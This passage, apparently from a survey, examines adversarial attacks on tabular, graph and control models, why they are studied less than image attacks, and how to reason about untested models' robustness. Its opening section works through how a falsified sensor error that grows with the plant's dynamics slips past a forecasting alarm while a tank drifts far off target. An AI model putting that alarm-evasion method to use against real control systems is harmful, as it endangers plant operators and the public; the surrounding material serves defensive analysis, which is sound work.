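Wang and colleagues' sulphuric acid tank, where altered readings silence the alarm while the acid rises, illustrates the threat but is not an experiment on a running plant. The controller with a gain of 0.6 can show how such a deception might develop over time. Add an alarm that forecasts each sensor reading from the previous reading and the controller's command, and sounds if the forecast is off by more than a threshold. If the sensor error is d at one step and d_next at the following one, the forecast is off by

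d_next − 1.1d.

An attacker who starts with an error of 0.01 and increases it by 10% at every step causes one discrepancy of 0.01 and none after that, because the false error grows exactly as the uncontrolled system would. After 49 steps, the reading is practically at the target, so the controller does nothing, but the true value is more than 1 away. After 100 steps, the true value is about 138 away.

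Limiting the sensor error to at most ε stops this, because the true value then ends up at most 1.2ε from the target, as before. But the alarm helps little, since a constant error of ε makes the forecast wrong by only 0.1ε. A test that only attacks the alarm would record a missed detection without measuring how far the plant had moved.

### Limits set by design

In classical robust control, an engineer first writes down a model of the system and the largest disturbance it must withstand, then chooses a controller that provably keeps the result acceptable. In the tank example, any gain k between 0.1 and 1.1 keeps the lasting deviation within kε/(k − 0.1), and the engineer can use this formula to choose k before building anything.

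The same approach can account for an inaccurate model. Suppose the growth factor could be anything from 1.0 to 1.2, rather than exactly 1.1. With a gain of 0.6, the deviation still stays within 1.5ε. With a gain of 0.2 and a growth factor of 1.2, the equation becomes x_next = x − 0.2d, and a constant sensor error keeps pushing the temperature away from its target forever. Yang and colleagues' controller applies this idea to a range of tyre stiffness values.

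Robust reinforcement learning has a similar goal. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* compares it to the "max-min" form of robust control, in which the designer maximises reward under the worst disturbance. Classical methods derive the worst case from equations, so the guarantee covers every disturbance within the limit. Reinforcement learning usually trains an attacker to look for it, and a better attacker may find a worse disturbance, as happened with the Ant between 2020 and 2021.

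Classical methods for verifying controllers, or designing them to withstand attack, offer guarantees, but Gleave and colleagues note that they are practical only in simple environments where the disturbance has few dimensions. They may work for a tank or a car's steering, but not for two wrestling humanoids.

Both approaches need a justified ε. The manufacturer's tests can provide one for ordinary sensor noise, but the design has to enforce a limit on the error an attacker can cause. Suppose a second thermometer, which the attacker can't reach, is accurate to 0.1 degrees, and the controller rejects any reading that differs from it by more than 0.3 degrees. An accepted reading can then be wrong by at most 0.4 degrees. If the controller uses the second thermometer whenever it rejects a reading from the first, a gain of 0.6 keeps the tank within 0.48 degrees of its target.

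## Why the gap exists

Researchers who note how little work exists on tables, graphs and control inputs usually give a reason, often in one sentence of an introduction. Hardly anyone has tested these reasons. There are seven main ones, and several could be true at once.

A reason that applies equally to image classifiers can't explain why they get more attention, even if it's true. An explanation should also predict something that a count or a date could contradict.

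### No number for "looks the same"

Attacks on image models have a standard budget of 8/255 per pixel value, which keeps the changed picture looking the same. Loan applications have no equivalent standard, so a researcher who attacks a lending model has to choose a measure of change and defend it to reviewers. This extra work may lead researchers to return to images.

*TabAttackBench* argues that the usual image measures "do not translate directly to tabular data". Dyrmishi and colleagues add that the field hasn't settled how its terms relate, for example whether a row that keeps its meaning is automatically plausible. In *Position*, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2024) suspect that machine learning on tables in general gets little attention partly because people can't judge tables by eye. Many papers on generated images and text rely mainly on such human judgement.

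Most of the papers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' review used a norm to attack tables, which suggests that the lack of a suitable one did not keep researchers away. It may have deterred some people, but a review of existing papers cannot show whether it did.

Control inputs are a stronger counterexample. A sensor's known error gives a meaningful budget for each input, yet the surveys found few attacks on networks that read such inputs. The missing norm better explains why papers on tables measure change in so many ways than why there are so few papers.

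### Private data and hand-written rules

A realistic test of a lending model needs loan data and the rules that connect its columns. Lenders keep most of their data private, and someone who knows lending has to write the rules. Image researchers have plenty of public pictures and need almost no rules, because nearly any small change to a picture gives another valid picture.

Maxime Cordy, who worked on both the review of table attacks and TabularBench, told TechTalks in *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* that the rules an attack must follow are specific to each field. An attack on rows of numbers could in principle work in any field, but one made for phishing needs substantial changes before it works on credit. Many of the real rules that Cordy's group saw were also not differentiable, so a gradient attack couldn't use them directly. Simonetto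 and colleagues point to secrecy as well. A lender may calculate further columns from an application before it reaches the model, and an outsider can't reproduce those columns without knowing how they were calculated.

If this is right, suitable public datasets should be rare, and TabularBench's five were indeed the only ones that Simonetto and colleagues could find. (They considered only data with two classes, so the number with documented rules may be higher.)

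| Dataset | Columns | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 28 | 9 |
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 14 |
| Intensive-care patients | 186 | 31 |
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7 |

Finding data with columns documented well enough to write rules for is probably harder than writing the rules. Writing nine or 14 rules doesn't seem like enough work to hold back a whole field.

Data are not scarce. Van Breugel and van der Schaar mention a public collection of 627 million tables, though such tables often lack labels for a particular task. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that academic datasets resemble a large share of those used in practice. Industrial datasets often had fewer features than the ones in security research. These findings are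 mildly reassuring about public data, but the survey covered the size of datasets, not the rules that relate their columns.

Privacy restricts image data as well as tables, since hospitals also protect their scans. It may explain why graph research uses public citation graphs as examples rather than banks' private payment networks. Privacy matters less in control research because researchers can generate data in a simulator, though an engineer still has to write the safety properties.

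### Benchmarks built for images

Researchers tend to choose problems that come with test data, code and earlier results to beat. Simonetto and colleagues hypothesize that research on tables lags partly because it has no standard benchmark, and they built TabularBench to provide one. *TabAttackBench* lists nine earlier benchmarks for adversarial attacks, of which six use images, one uses questions about images, one uses graphs and one uses time series. The list omits TabularBench, which appeared a year earlier, but most of the benchmarks would still use images if it were included.

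If ready-made tests steer research, work should gather around them even where nobody would gain from an attack. This happened with graphs, where most attacks target models that sort scientific papers by topic. Verification researchers have used the same 45 neural networks for aircraft since 2017, although these networks were only an early prototype. Most gradient attacks on tables adapt an attack designed for images.

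It is less clear whether the benchmarks or the research came first. People build leaderboards when they have many results to compare. RobustBench, a robustness leaderboard for images, dates from 2020, seven years after Szegedy and colleagues' paper and only a year before the number of vision papers peaked. The literature was already large by then, so RobustBench can't have started it.

Public datasets alone didn't create a common test. A German credit dataset has been public since 1994 and the Adult census data since 1996, both before CIFAR-10 existed. Researchers who attacked tabular models still spread their work over 61 datasets.

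A better test would be whether a new benchmark attracts new researchers. TabularBench has been available since 2024, but the three studies that report results for its attack all come from the group that built it. So the evidence supports a modest version of this explanation, in which shared benchmarks determine what people study within a field and help it accumulate results. There is little evidence that a lack of benchmarks kept researchers out of the field.

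### The late arrival of deep networks

Tree ensembles, long the standard models for tables, have no useful gradient. Researchers therefore had few tabular models to use gradient attacks on until deep networks became competitive on tables.

Simonetto and colleagues note that random forests and XGBoost often beat deep networks on tabular data, and that deep learning for tables has only recently matured enough to make its robustness a natural next subject. Rajhans and Khawarev complain that robustness research concentrates on neural networks even though working security systems widely use tree-based models.

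In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They classed 88 as work on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of those 88, 78 considered only deep learning, even though many models used in security are trees.

The dates also fit this explanation. The five networks in TabularBench date from 2018 to 2021, and papers on attacking tables first appeared in 2018 and peaked in 2021. But vision papers increased over nearly the same years, so the rise in both may only reflect the growth of adversarial research in general.

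Researchers also seem not to have needed deep networks to attack tables. The earliest demonstrations, in 2004, fooled linear spam filters. Of the 61 attacks on tables, 32 are black-box, and many of these work on trees. Deep networks probably did make tables more attractive to people who already had gradient attacks.

### Whether machine learning as a whole neglects tables

The gap might also be part of a wider neglect of tables in machine learning. If few papers deal with tables at all, few will deal with attacks on them, and the shortage of robustness research needs no separate explanation.

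To support their call for more research on tabular foundation models, van Breugel and van der Schaar searched the titles and abstracts of all papers accepted at three leading conferences. They counted papers that contained both a term for foundation models ("foundation model", "llm" or "cross-dataset") and a term for tables ("tabular", "table" or "cross-table").

| Conference | Accepted papers | Papers with both terms | Share |
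|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | 1,828 | 2 | 0.11% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 3,218 | 6 | 0.19% |
| ICLR 2024 | 2,250 | 7 | 0.31% |

The search matched 15 of 7,296 papers, or about 0.2%, but this overstates the amount of relevant work. Some of the papers test language models on questions about tables, which is a different task from classifying rows. At least three have titles on unrelated topics (planning, agents in open worlds and caching for large models). Some of these may have matched because the search accepted any word beginning with "table", including "tabletop".

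Van Breugel and van der Schaar ran the same kind of search for images, language, graphs and time series, and describe tables as heavily underrepresented. But the comparison is skewed toward language, because the term "llm" counted as a sign of both a foundation model and language. A single mention of it was enough to count a paper as a language paper, while a paper on tables needed two separate matches.

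The larger limitation is that the search excluded all work on tables outside foundation models, such as a paper on a better tree method or on a network trained on one hospital's records. The figures therefore show that researchers working on foundation models largely ignored tables in 2023 and early 2024, but not that machine learning as a whole did.

Some evidence suggests that machine learning researchers haven't neglected tables. Van Breugel and van der Schaar observe that data-science competitions such as Kaggle and the KDD Cup focus mainly on tables. They also cite six comparisons of trees and neural networks from 2021 to 2023.

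Tables may get less attention in robustness research than in machine learning as a whole. Checking this would require their share of all machine-learning papers and their share of papers on attacks, but neither figure seems to exist. If both were 3%, for example, tables would be getting proportionally as much attention in robustness research as in the rest of the field.

The robustness gap and the lack of tabular foundation models seem to share some causes. Van Breugel and van der Schaar attribute the lack of foundation models to scarce data, people's inability to judge tables by eye, and the difficulty of beating tree models. The first two also come up as reasons for the robustness gap. The third is different because it discourages people from proposing new models but not from attacking old ones. An attack paper only needs a model that fails, and tree models such as XGBoost fail readily.

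### Attackers with cheaper means

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers defeat machine-learning systems with simple tricks, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. Their paper grew out of a 2022 research seminar where some industry participants kept remarking that "real attackers guess". The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

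They then looked at three real cases. The first was a commercial phishing website detector that uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, it gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, they found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

The second case was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The upper layers stop most attacks, including those that need many queries, and deep learning helps mainly in the last layer. The system uses several layers to reach a decision and doesn't decide immediately, so a spammer may not learn which message failed, or even that a model was involved. An attack that needs thousands of quick responses would be hard to run against such a system.

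The third was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The quicker method may well be cheaper for a criminal, yet researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes in queries. Only three of the papers in Apruzzese and colleagues' count gave any cost in dollars, and none included people's time.

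*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) both argue that gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical. The 2026 paper argues that attackers can't see a working detector's gradients, can't freely query it, and must keep tightly linked features consistent. It considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model more practical. Both papers cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of gradient attacks in practice, so they are not independent evidence of it.

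The evidence that such attacks are absent is also weaker than it looks. The phishing study examined pages that the detector was unsure about. An attack that pushed a page well past the decision boundary would have produced a confident wrong answer, so nobody would have sent that page to an expert. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this kind of difficulty in their slides, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

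In Grosse and colleagues' survey, respondents' systems often allowed far less access than researchers assume, and black-box attacks in the literature tend to need an impractical number of queries. But the basic conditions for all six attacks they studied, including evasion, did exist in practice, and an earlier survey had recorded real-world cases of evasion.

An attacker without gradients may also behave much like one who has them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that a real attacker might try random changes and keep those that work, and treats this as the same search as its gradient attack, but with randomly chosen candidates. Square Attack, which was so effective against XGBoost, also uses random search.

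A more basic problem with this argument as an explanation of the gap is that it applies to images at least as much as to tables. If researchers chose what to study based on real threats, they would start with payments, spam and network traffic, which criminals manipulate every day, and leave photographs until near the end.

The argument can still explain part of the gap if table research needs a practical justification and image research doesn't. Researchers can study adversarial photographs simply to learn how models process images, but those who work on credit scoring have to explain who would attack the model and why. Consistent with this, most of the table papers about a particular field deal with security, where hostile users are most obvious. Shapira and colleagues also found that black-box attacks make up as much as 60% of attacks in the network field, while white-box attacks make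 up about 55% in vision. This suggests that researchers in the network field take an attacker's limited access into account.

Low demand from industry may matter more than researchers' motives. Companies that don't worry about adversarial examples have little reason to share data or open their systems. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that real systems are closed to researchers, who have to build substitutes. If companies don't worry because attackers have easier methods, those methods could contribute to the shortage of realistic data.

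### The same question under other names

Some of the missing research may exist but not use the term "adversarial example". Work on tables is scattered, which Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute largely to researchers' habit of writing about one application at a time. Of the 53 papers, 14 came out in cybersecurity venues, 14 in AI and machine learning venues, eight in data mining venues, and the rest elsewhere or only as preprints. Surveys of attacks on intrusion detectors and spam filters appeared before any review of attacks on tabular models in general.

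If much work is hidden in this way, searching by application should find far more of it than searching by input type. The low yield of the review's own database search is weak evidence for this, but no one has done a full count.

The case is stronger for control. An engineer who calculates how far a bounded sensor error can push a tank's temperature is studying the same problem as an attacker, but with older tools and different terms. Verification overlaps even more directly, because a tool that searches a region for violations of a safety property is looking for much the same thing as an attack. The 2026 verification competition had about half as many benchmarks on controlled systems as on images. Publications on attacks almost certainly favor images more heavily than that, although a competition's benchmarks depend on who submits them and don't measure how much research exists.

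Fraud and phishing teams may do a lot of robustness work that they never publish. For example, the experts who sorted through thousands of uncertain phishing pages were studying evasion every month, even if their employer called it something else.

Counting this hidden work would narrow the gap but not close it, because the work often addresses a different question. Last year's fraud cases show what criminals tried, but not the worst they could have done. A proof about a tank with two or three variables may not apply to a neural network with thousands of parameters. The competition also gives no sign of a hidden literature on verification for tables.

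### The shift to language models

Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest, without giving data, that interest in foundation models and generative AI "may have contributed" to a relative decline in work on tables after 2021.

Their own lists of attacks make it possible to check, because they give a year for each one. Of the 53 papers, 25 date from 2019 to 2021 and 27 from 2022 to 2024. The field stopped growing, but it didn't shrink. The weakest of the later years was 2022, with seven papers. In 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, the number was back to 11. If language models had drawn researchers away, the drop should have come later and lasted longer. (With so few papers a year, chance could produce most of these movements.)

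*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) lists surveys of AI security by subject and year. The four on language models all date from 2024 or later, which fits a new wave of interest. But two of the five on adversarial examples are just as recent, so the older subject hadn't disappeared. Because the list was compiled for another purpose, it can't show much more than that.

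This shift also can't have started the gap, because the gap already existed in 2019, before the shift. If the shift slowed work on images too, it would have left the ratio of image work to table work roughly unchanged.

### Text, graphs and control as test cases

The lack of a natural norm doesn't by itself explain why the literature on tables is small and disorganised, because text and graphs lack one too. Swapping one word can leave a sentence's meaning intact or reverse it, and many small changes to text produce spelling or grammar mistakes. Adding one link to a graph can be trivial or can change the right answer. Both were still established topics by 2019, and Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the work on text as mature, with several well-established surveys.

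The size of the literature on text depends on how papers are counted. Shapira and colleagues' dataset contains about three times as many cybersecurity papers as language papers up to 2021. Since many cybersecurity models take tables as input, there may have been at least as many papers on tables as on text. But text became a distinct subject earlier, with its own surveys and benchmarks.

The missing norm can explain only part of the gap. Text, graphs and tables all lack one, and all have been studied less than images, as far as anyone has counted. But the missing norm can't explain why graphs became a recognised topic so much earlier than tables, or why there are few attacks on control inputs, for which a norm often works well.

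The late arrival of deep networks explains the graph case better. The standard graph model is a neural network, so researchers could adapt gradient attacks to it once they had a way to handle links that are either present or absent. They also had the Cora dataset as a shared benchmark. Tables had neither a standard neural model nor a shared benchmark. Control had shared benchmarks in the aircraft networks and the simulated robots, but working systems mostly relied on lookup tables and classical controllers. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from only a few input types, compared after the fact.

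The table sets out how each explanation stands and where it applies.

| Explanation | Evidence | Tables | Graphs | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No natural norm | Conjecture; most table papers used a norm anyway | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Private data, hand-written rules | Counts show few suitable datasets, not that this deterred anyone | Yes | Mainly payment networks and the like | Only for safety properties |
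| Benchmarks built for images | Counts of benchmarks; cause and effect unclear | Yes | Less, since Cora | Less, since ACAS Xu and MuJoCo |
| Late deep networks | 78 of 88 security papers covered only deep learning | Yes | No | Probably |
| Cheaper means of attack | Three case studies and a survey | Yes, but also images | Probably, but also images | Unknown |
| Other names | Scattered venues; no full count | Partly | Partly | Strongly |
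| Shift to language models | Conjecture; yearly counts give it little support | Little | Unknown | Unknown |

Even the explanations supported by data lack direct evidence of cause. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about their systems, but none of these studies asked researchers why they chose images. The opinions are also less independent than they appear, because the TechTalks interview, TabularBench and Dyrmishi and colleagues' review all involve the same group in Luxembourg. Its members make much of the case for private data, missing benchmarks and the shift to language models as explanations.

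Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which have usable gradients and now compete with XGBoost, will soon allow a better test of the explanation based on deep networks. If the lack of such models held research back, the number of papers about attacks on tables should rise well above about nine a year. Studies of attacks on these models appeared in 2025 and 2026, but the systematic count ends in 2024.

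## What can be inferred about a model that nobody has attacked

Most models for tables, graphs or sensor values have never been the target of a published attack, so an assessor has to infer their robustness from other evidence. The assessor might conclude that a model is robust because no attack on it is known, or that it is fragile because image classifiers are. They might also assume that a defence that protects image classifiers will protect this model.

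### When no attack is known

Suppose an assessor thinks a lending model is as likely to be fragile as robust, where "fragile" means that an attacker within the threat model could change many of its decisions. Someone then attacks the model and fails. How reassuring this is depends on how often the attack would have exposed a fragile model. With p as the prior probability of fragility and s as the attack's chance of exposing it, Bayes' rule gives

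P(fragile, given a failed attack) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

Suppose an attack is run on 100 fragile models and 100 robust ones. If it exposes 90% of the fragile models, the other 10 survive along with all 100 robust ones, so 9% of the survivors are fragile. If it exposes only 20%, 80 fragile models survive, and 44% of the survivors are fragile.

| Chance of exposing a fragile model | Still fragile, from a prior of 50% | Still fragile, from a prior of 90% |
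|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 81% | 16% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% | 88% |
| 0% (nobody tried) | 50% | 90% |

A simple gradient attack found 38 of the 47 known violations in the ACAS Xu networks, or 81%. Such detection rates are rare because measuring one requires a set of models or properties already known to fail. The same rate also can't safely be assumed elsewhere. CAPGD, a gradient attack for tabular data, revealed no weakness in any of the networks trained on botnet traffic, but a longer genetic search reduced the accuracy of some of them to almost zero.

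The absence of a published attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being fragile. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that someone has attacked this kind of model and would have published a success, and that the attack would have exposed a fragile model 90% of the time. If the model is fragile, the chance of a published attack is 9%, so finding none lowers the probability of fragility from 50% to 48%.

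Several failed attacks are stronger evidence of robustness than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model has a 50% probability of being fragile, and each attack has a 20% chance of succeeding if it is. Ten independent failures would lower the probability of fragility to about 10%. But ten attacks that all estimate a gradient from tiny changes would fail together on a tree ensemble, leaving the probability near 44%. For the same reason, a long search by one method can be weaker evidence than a short search by another.

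### Random tests and deliberate search

Random testing can put an upper bound on how often a model fails on inputs like those in the test. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance that 3,000 independent tests all pass is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 3,000 passes rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. But an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random and needs to reach only one failure.

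An attack can change a linear model's score far more than random noise of the same size. If the model has d inputs, each with weight 1/√d, its weight vector has Euclidean length one. When each input moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the score is ε for any d. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by d × ε/√d = ε√d.

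| Inputs | Example | Typical random effect | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Aircraft encounter | ε | 2.2ε |
| 28 | Loan application | ε | 5.3ε |
| 756 | Botnet traffic | ε | 27.5ε |
| 150,528 | Colour image, 224 by 224 pixels | ε | 388ε |

If the image model's score is 10ε from the threshold, random changes of size ε would flip the decision less than once in 10²¹ tests, but an attacker could flip it with changes about 1/39 as large.

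This also holds for unequal weights. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs that tolerates random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi (2016) extended the comparison to nonlinear classifiers and found that they resist random noise if their decision boundaries don't curve too much.

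With five inputs, random tests do better, since one in 32 random choices of direction is the worst, but they can still miss a small pocket of wrong answers. A pocket that spans 1% of each input's range fills 0.01⁵, or one part in ten billion, of the input space. A million random tests have a 0.01% chance of landing in it. An attacker, however, can follow the gradient there, or a verifier can search the whole region.

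An attacker can also do more harm over time by making a series of small errors point the same way. For example, the constant sensor error pushed the tank's temperature further off target than random errors did. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that standard tests of reinforcement-learning agents find rare, catastrophic failures so inefficiently that they can create a false sense of safety.

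### The argument from dimension

The gap between 2.2ε and 388ε suggests that image classifiers may be fragile largely because they have so many inputs. If so, their fragility is poor evidence of how fragile a model with 5 or 28 inputs is.

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the worst effect would grow in proportion to the input dimension d. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this to √d. The growth is slower because engineers start training with smaller weights when a neuron has more inputs. They proved that the √d rule holds for a wide class of deep networks, almost regardless of how the layers connect.

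The proof covers untrained networks. It assumes that the weights are random and independent between layers, with a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs. It also assumes that each neuron's ReLU blocks half of its inputs independently of the weights. Training breaks these assumptions, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the rule on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds no information. After ordinary training, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries still grew with √d. Strong adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it.

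Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result about every possible classifier, trained or not. Scale each of n inputs to run from 0 to 1, and take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible inputs. Let U be the highest probability density of that class. A random member of the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

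1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

(This is the version with a misprint in the exponent corrected, as a later paper by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues gives it.)

If two classes each fill half of the input space evenly, U is 2, and the formula gives 98.6% for ε = 1. Whether a distance of 1 is small depends on n, which doesn't appear in the formula. Spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, that distance changes each by 0.0026, less than one brightness step, while over five inputs it changes each by 0.45, nearly half of its range. The theorem holds in both cases but guarantees a small change only for the image.

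A second theorem by Shafahi and colleagues covers attacks that change a limited number of values, which suits tables better. For the same two classes, it guarantees a 99% chance of an adversarial example if the attacker may change about 950 of the image's 150,528 values, or 0.6%. For a loan application with 28 columns, the same guarantee requires letting the attacker change 13.

The guarantee also depends on the norm. Under L-infinity with the usual image budget of 8/255, the first formula gives a negative number even when U is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

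### Why real data escape the theorems

The weak point of these guarantees is U. Real pictures of a cat occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so their density there is enormous and the formula can give a value below zero.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts nearly all its probability into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows. If every class has such a region and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, though the proof doesn't give a general way to find it. In one of their examples, a single hyperplane robustly separates two classes, and Shafahi and colleagues' guarantee is vacuous because the density has no upper bound.

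Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked whether this holds for real pictures. They fitted a box around each class of vegetable seed photographs, at 96 by 96 pixels, and found an average volume of about e^(−80,000). They needed more pictures than pixel values, so they made many altered copies of each picture, and the estimate describes the copies as well as the originals. At that size, the theorem predicts nothing about such pictures.

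Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained classifiers on three sets of pictures, each at four sizes, and attacked the most robust classifier at each size. Larger pictures were easier to attack. When the pictures grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side, the mean squared change needed for a 90% success rate fell by a factor of about six on photographs of food and more than 20 on pictures made by image generators. The number of inputs rose by a factor of 39, so the √d rule predicts a 39-fold fall. The direction therefore fits the rule, but the size of the effect depends on the task. The researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry or the design of neural networks.

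Other measurements suggest that the vulnerability comes from the networks rather than from the geometry of the data. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found a large gap between the errors of the best robust image models and the limits that geometry implies. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) estimates that geometry alone would allow a CIFAR-10 classifier more than 93.7% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The most robust model that Bunzel lists reaches 75.28%. Nobody knows whether training can produce a classifier that reaches the estimated limit.

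Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the number of inputs is not the basic cause of vulnerability to adversarial attacks. They proved that enlarging handwritten digits by copying pixels leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged if the L2 budget grows with the picture. They also found that a classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values, was far easier to fool than one for digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels, with or without adversarial training.

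This matters for tables, where the number of columns depends partly on the encoding. Turning one categorical column into 50 columns of zeros and ones raises d without adding information. It also violates the theorem's density assumption, because all the probability then sits on isolated values.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose measuring a different quantity, the number of dimensions filled by the inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. They estimated it by sampling such inputs. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072, while real pictures of a class fill about 20 or fewer. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the network's set had fewer dimensions. Their explanation is that a set which fills nearly all of the dimensions passes close to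 every picture. This explanation gives little reason to expect fragility in a collision-avoidance network, because the encounters that really call for a left turn also vary in all five inputs.

### Why few inputs don't make a model safe

The figure of 2.2ε assumes a weight vector of length one, but a trained network's slope can be much steeper. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that the largest effect of a small change under L-infinity is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A network with five inputs and a slope 174 times as steep is therefore as sensitive as the image model in the table. A decision tree is even more sensitive at its thresholds, where an arbitrarily small change can make the output jump.

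The perturbation budget may also be larger. An image attacker has to keep each pixel within about 3% of its range, but an applicant who invents an income may face no such limit. However, an attacker often controls only some of the inputs. If the botnet traffic model had equal weights and an attacker could change only 20 of its 756 columns, the worst effect would drop from 27.5ε to 0.7ε.

A model with few inputs can still fail. Attacks succeeded against the intrusion detector with four columns and the Hopper robot with 11 state variables, and some of the five-input aircraft networks violate their safety properties.

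Results from models with the same kind of input, tested under similar constraints, are a better starting point than results from image classifiers. Even these results vary widely. The same attack on the same loan data defeated some neural networks completely and did limited damage to another. An assessor could reasonably start by assuming that an ordinary neural network on loan data is probably fragile, but would still have to attack the model itself.

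### Borrowing a defence from images

A defence that protects image classifiers will protect another model only if several conditions hold. First, someone must have shown with adaptive attacks that the defence works on images. Most image defences fail this test, and graph defences did little better when retested with adaptive attacks.

The defence must also cover the changes that an attacker can make in the new setting. Adversarial training against small pixel changes prepares a model for small changes to every input, but a fraudster might instead switch one category or add one link. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that adversarial training against small changes amounts to penalising steep gradients. This helps to explain why it should transfer to, for instance, a smooth network that reads sensor values. A decision tree, however, has no gradient to penalise, and switching a category is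 too large a change for the gradient to predict its effect.

The right answer must also stay the same for every input change used in training. Otherwise, the defence trains the model to make mistakes, as it would for a collision-avoidance network near a point where the correct turn switches between left and right.

Some defences rely on a property of images that tables lack. JPEG compression removes fine detail by exploiting the similarity of neighbouring pixels, but neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated, such as age and postcode. Rounding can be applied to tables, for example by a lender who rounds incomes to the nearest thousand. But an applicant with an income of 40,499 can then raise the rounded figure from 40,000 to 41,000 by adding one, so rounding moves the weak spots without removing them.

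Shafahi and colleagues also mention the option of letting a classifier output "don't know", though an attacker could still push inputs into that category. A lender can send such applications to a loan officer, at some cost, but a collision-avoidance system has no time for human review.

Finally, the defence is worth using only if its benefit outweighs the loss of ordinary accuracy, and that benefit may be smaller than it is on images. On the enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, adversarial training worked as if it first shrank them back to their original size. If it helps partly by cancelling the effect of surplus inputs, a model with five inputs has less to gain.

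Robustness findings may not carry over even between image tasks. In Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' tests, adversarial training produced the most robust model in 11 of 12 combinations of image set and size, but the best network design changed with the task. On tables, the measured effect of adversarial training ranges from a large gain to serious harm. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness. They found that most reported experiments only on images, even when their arguments were general, and warn that the findings may not hold for other kinds of data.

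### How FRAME fills a missing record

These inferences can enter a risk assessment without anyone stating them. FRAME, the method by Shapira and colleagues for ranking attacks on a given system, needs a success rate for every attack, including those that nobody has tried on such a system. For an attack carried out purely by digital means, its score is

score = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact, with a maximum of 10.

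Feasibility and impact come from a questionnaire that the system's owner fills in. FRAME multiplies the answers about what the attack requires, puts the product on a logarithmic scale, and converts it to a number from 0 to 1. Impact should rise with the number and severity of the possible harms, but the printed formula makes it fall, probably because a "1 −" is missing. If the attack can also take physical form, FRAME combines the two likelihoods as 1 − (1 − L₁)(1 − L₂).

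FRAME calculates the success rate from the dataset of published attacks. If any records match both the attack and the system exactly, it averages only those. Otherwise, it relaxes the criteria step by step, averages the records found at each step, and combines these averages using preset weights that favour closer matches.

Take a network that calculates power flow, with no exact match. The weights and rates here are invented for illustration.

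| Records found | Average success rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Same attack, other models that read rows of numbers | 40% | 3 |
| Same attack, models that read time series | 70% | 2 |
| Same attack, any model, mostly image classifiers | 95% | 1 |

The combined rate is (3 × 40 + 2 × 70 + 1 × 95) / 6, or about 59%. With a feasibility of 0.5 and an impact of 0.8, the score is 2.4. A true success rate of 5% would give a score of 0.2, and a rate of 95% would give 3.8. The owner sees only the score and can't distinguish it from one based on twenty attacks on power-flow networks.

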